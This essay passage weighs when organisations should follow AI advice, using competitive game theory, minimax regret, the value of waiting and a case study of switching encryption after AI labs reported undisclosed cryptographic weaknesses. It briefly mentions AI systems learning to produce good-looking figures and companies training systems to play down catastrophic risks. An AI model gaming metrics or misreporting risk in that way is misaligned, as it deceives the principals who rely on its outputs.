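Sceptics ask how anyone would know that the advice was good. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to reject correct moral advice if it differs too much from their existing beliefs. He treats this as a reason to let AI decide, but someone who cannot judge the advice cannot tell whether a surprising recommendation is correct.

Supporters of AI advisers share some of this doubt. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted advisers could warn people about runaway AI progress, if it is dangerous, and help governments agree on a response. He assumes the advice will be good, but says this may be too hard to confirm. He also warns that AI companies have a strong incentive to make their systems play down catastrophic risks.

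Advice can still be useful when nobody can check its conclusion. A government could ask an AI system which treaties have failed, which assumptions a policy depends on, and what early signs would show that the policy was going wrong. Officials can check most of these answers and then make the decision themselves. This is slower than Bentham's Bulldog wants, and may be too slow in a crisis that lasts minutes.

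### Losing ground to rivals who defer

A principal who keeps to her default may also lose to competitors who let AI decide. A company that waits for its board to approve every price change will struggle against one whose AI system changes prices each minute. If the more cautious companies close, AI will make the decisions even if no one has shown that it makes them well.

But the rivals a company can see are a misleading sample, because they exclude those that collapsed. Suppose 100 companies defer to AI, and each grows by 20% a year but has a 10% chance of collapsing in any year. After five years about 59 are left, each nearly 2.5 times its original size. A company that kept to its default and grew by a steady 8% a year is only 1.47 times its original size, so it seems to have fallen far behind. Yet the average for all 100 companies, counting those that collapsed as zero, is also 1.47. Some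 of the survivors' success may also not be real, if their AI systems have learned to produce good-looking figures, as Christiano feared.

The reply is weaker if the survivors can use their size to drive the cautious company out of business. In that case, the cautious company can copy the methods that have worked, which is often cheaper than discovering them, or support rules that bind everyone. Suppose two rivals each earn 3 if both check their AI systems' decisions. If only one stops checking, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both stop, each earns 2. Each rival earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop and earn 2 instead of 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

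If accidents reduce the 4 to 2.5, each company does better by continuing to check as long as the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Goldhaber hopes that shared, trustworthy advice would reveal such risks to everyone. He warns that if some groups listen to cautious AI systems while others race ahead, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. A law that fines companies for failing to check would also reduce the 4, without requiring them to trust the same adviser.

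### Choosing without a probability

The threshold for following advice requires an estimate of the chance that the advice is right, and a principal lacks that estimate in a one-off decision. *Minimax regret* is a rule that does not require it. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been. The principal finds the largest regret each option could cause, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

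Suppose a company could let an AI system direct its whole strategy, try this in one division, or keep its present plan. The table shows gains in millions of dollars compared with the present plan.

| Option | Gain if the AI is good | Gain if it is bad | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | −80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| One division | 60 | −10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
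| Present plan | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The trial in one division has the smallest maximum regret, at $40 million. The present plan has the largest, even though it is the only option that cannot lose money by this measure.

A weakness of the method is that adding an option the company would never choose can change the method's recommendation. Suppose the company could also borrow heavily to expand on the AI system's advice, gaining $150 million if the system is good and losing $200 million if it is bad. The trial's largest regret rises to $90 million, because it now falls short of a possible $150 million gain. The largest regret from handing over the whole company is still $80 million, so the method now recommends handing it over. The company should therefore list only options it would seriously consider.

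The company can also calculate which option has the highest average gain for each probability that the AI system is good. The trial is best if that probability is between 14% and 64%, so a rough estimate such as "probably between 20% and 60%" is enough to choose it. If the probability is below 14%, the company should keep its present plan, even if minimax regret recommends another option.

### The value of waiting

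A principal can sometimes wait until she knows more, which is most valuable when one of the options is irreversible. Suppose the company would have to dismiss its planning staff to hand over its whole strategy, and could not rebuild the team. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI system is good. Handing over now gains $46 million on average (0.7 × $100 million − 0.3 × $80 million).

Now suppose it could run the AI system alongside its staff for a year, which would reveal whether the system is good but reduce the possible gain by $10 million, to $90 million. It would hand over only if the system proved good, so it would gain 0.7 × 90, or $63 million, on average. Waiting is therefore worth $17 million more than acting now, even though acting now looked profitable.

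Waiting is better as long as

$$p\,k<(1-p)\,L$$

where $p$ is the chance that the system is good, $k$ is what the delay costs if it is, and $L$ is the loss that waiting avoids if it is bad. With these figures, the company should wait if the delay costs less than about $34 million. If the trial would expose a bad system only half the time, the limit falls to about $17 million. If the year would reveal nothing, there is no reason to wait.

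Before delaying a large decision, a principal should write down what she expects to learn and by when. If she writes only "We will wait until AI is better understood," she won't know when to stop waiting.

### When the default is the dangerous choice

The same reasoning can favor acting early, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. A town that keeps to its usual plan while a river rises cannot evacuate once the road floods, whereas an unnecessary evacuation means people lose a night at home.

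A rule can also stop being safe when conditions change. "Replace the encryption when the equipment wears out" is a sensible way to save money while the encryption is secure. If someone may soon be able to break it, the same rule leaves exposed every message sent before the equipment wears out.

### Switching encryption on evidence nobody can see

In December 2026, organizations had to decide whether to abandon such a default without seeing the evidence against it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not publish the methods or name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

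Outsiders can normally check such a claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how easy it was to check an attack that Anthropic published in July on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack could run in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. In December, outsiders could only guess what was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects two of their reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume the worst about both main older families, RSA and elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspected that common elliptic curves were affected but thought RSA might remain usable for a while.

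Governments had seen more. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies confirmed the disclosures and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the discovery was new and valid. The British agency had learned of it from its US partner, so the two confirmations are not fully independent.

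The companies' behavior is better evidence than their statement, because acting costs money and issuing a warning does not. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the switch of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Organizations following a government plan to switch to post-quantum methods also needed the evidence only to decide whether to switch sooner. A June executive order already required US agencies to move their most important systems by 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures, and everything else by 2035. Britain wanted its highest-priority systems switched by the end of 2030.

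Suppose an aerospace supplier plans to replace its old encryption in 2030, and its designs must stay secret for decades. Switching in 2027 would cost an extra $2 million. If attackers can break the old encryption before 2030, the supplier loses $50 million under its present plan. Switching early would prevent only 60% of that loss, because some messages have already leaked.

| Total cost | Attack before 2030 | No attack before 2030 |
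|---|---|---|
| Switch in 2027 | $22 million | $2 million |
| Switch in 2030 | $50 million | $0 |

The largest regret from switching early is $2 million, compared with $28 million from keeping to the plan. On average, switching early is cheaper if the chance of an attack is above 2/30, or 6.7%. If the supplier had put this chance at 3% before the announcement, the news would only have to be about 2.3 times as likely when an attack is coming as when one isn't to raise it to 6.7%. Official confirmation and the companies' hurry probably meet that standard, even without the details.

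Waiting for the details to come out would harm this supplier. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and no future upgrade can protect a message they have already copied. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning that some equipment organizations buy today may be impossible to secure later.

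Suppose an online shop has data that soon loses its value, switching early would cost it $200,000, and an attack would cost it $500,000. With the same 60% protection, switching early would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were above 67%. The British official did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and said that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the new protection anyway. The shop can keep its software up to date and follow its existing plan. The NCSC, the British agency, likewise called for urgent action but in line with its existing timetable.

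New encryption is not always safer, either. HAWK was a post-quantum scheme, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that an AI model helped find the attack that significantly weakened it. A few days before the December statement, Anthropic also published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice methods, the kind of mathematics behind the main new standards. The company said the attack had no practical consequences yet but lowered its long-term confidence in some of these methods. Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026) reports that the agency advised organizations to keep to their existing timetables for switching.

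The supplier should therefore speed up but stay able to change course. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the real measure of readiness as agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. The supplier can start by listing where it uses the old encryption methods, then protect the data that must stay secret longest and stop buying equipment that it cannot update. Where its software allows, it can combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

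Secret evidence was enough here because the supplier already planned to switch, the new standards were public, and the extra cost was small compared with the possible loss. If the same companies had asked the supplier to adopt their own secret algorithm, the supplier should have refused until outside cryptographers could examine it.
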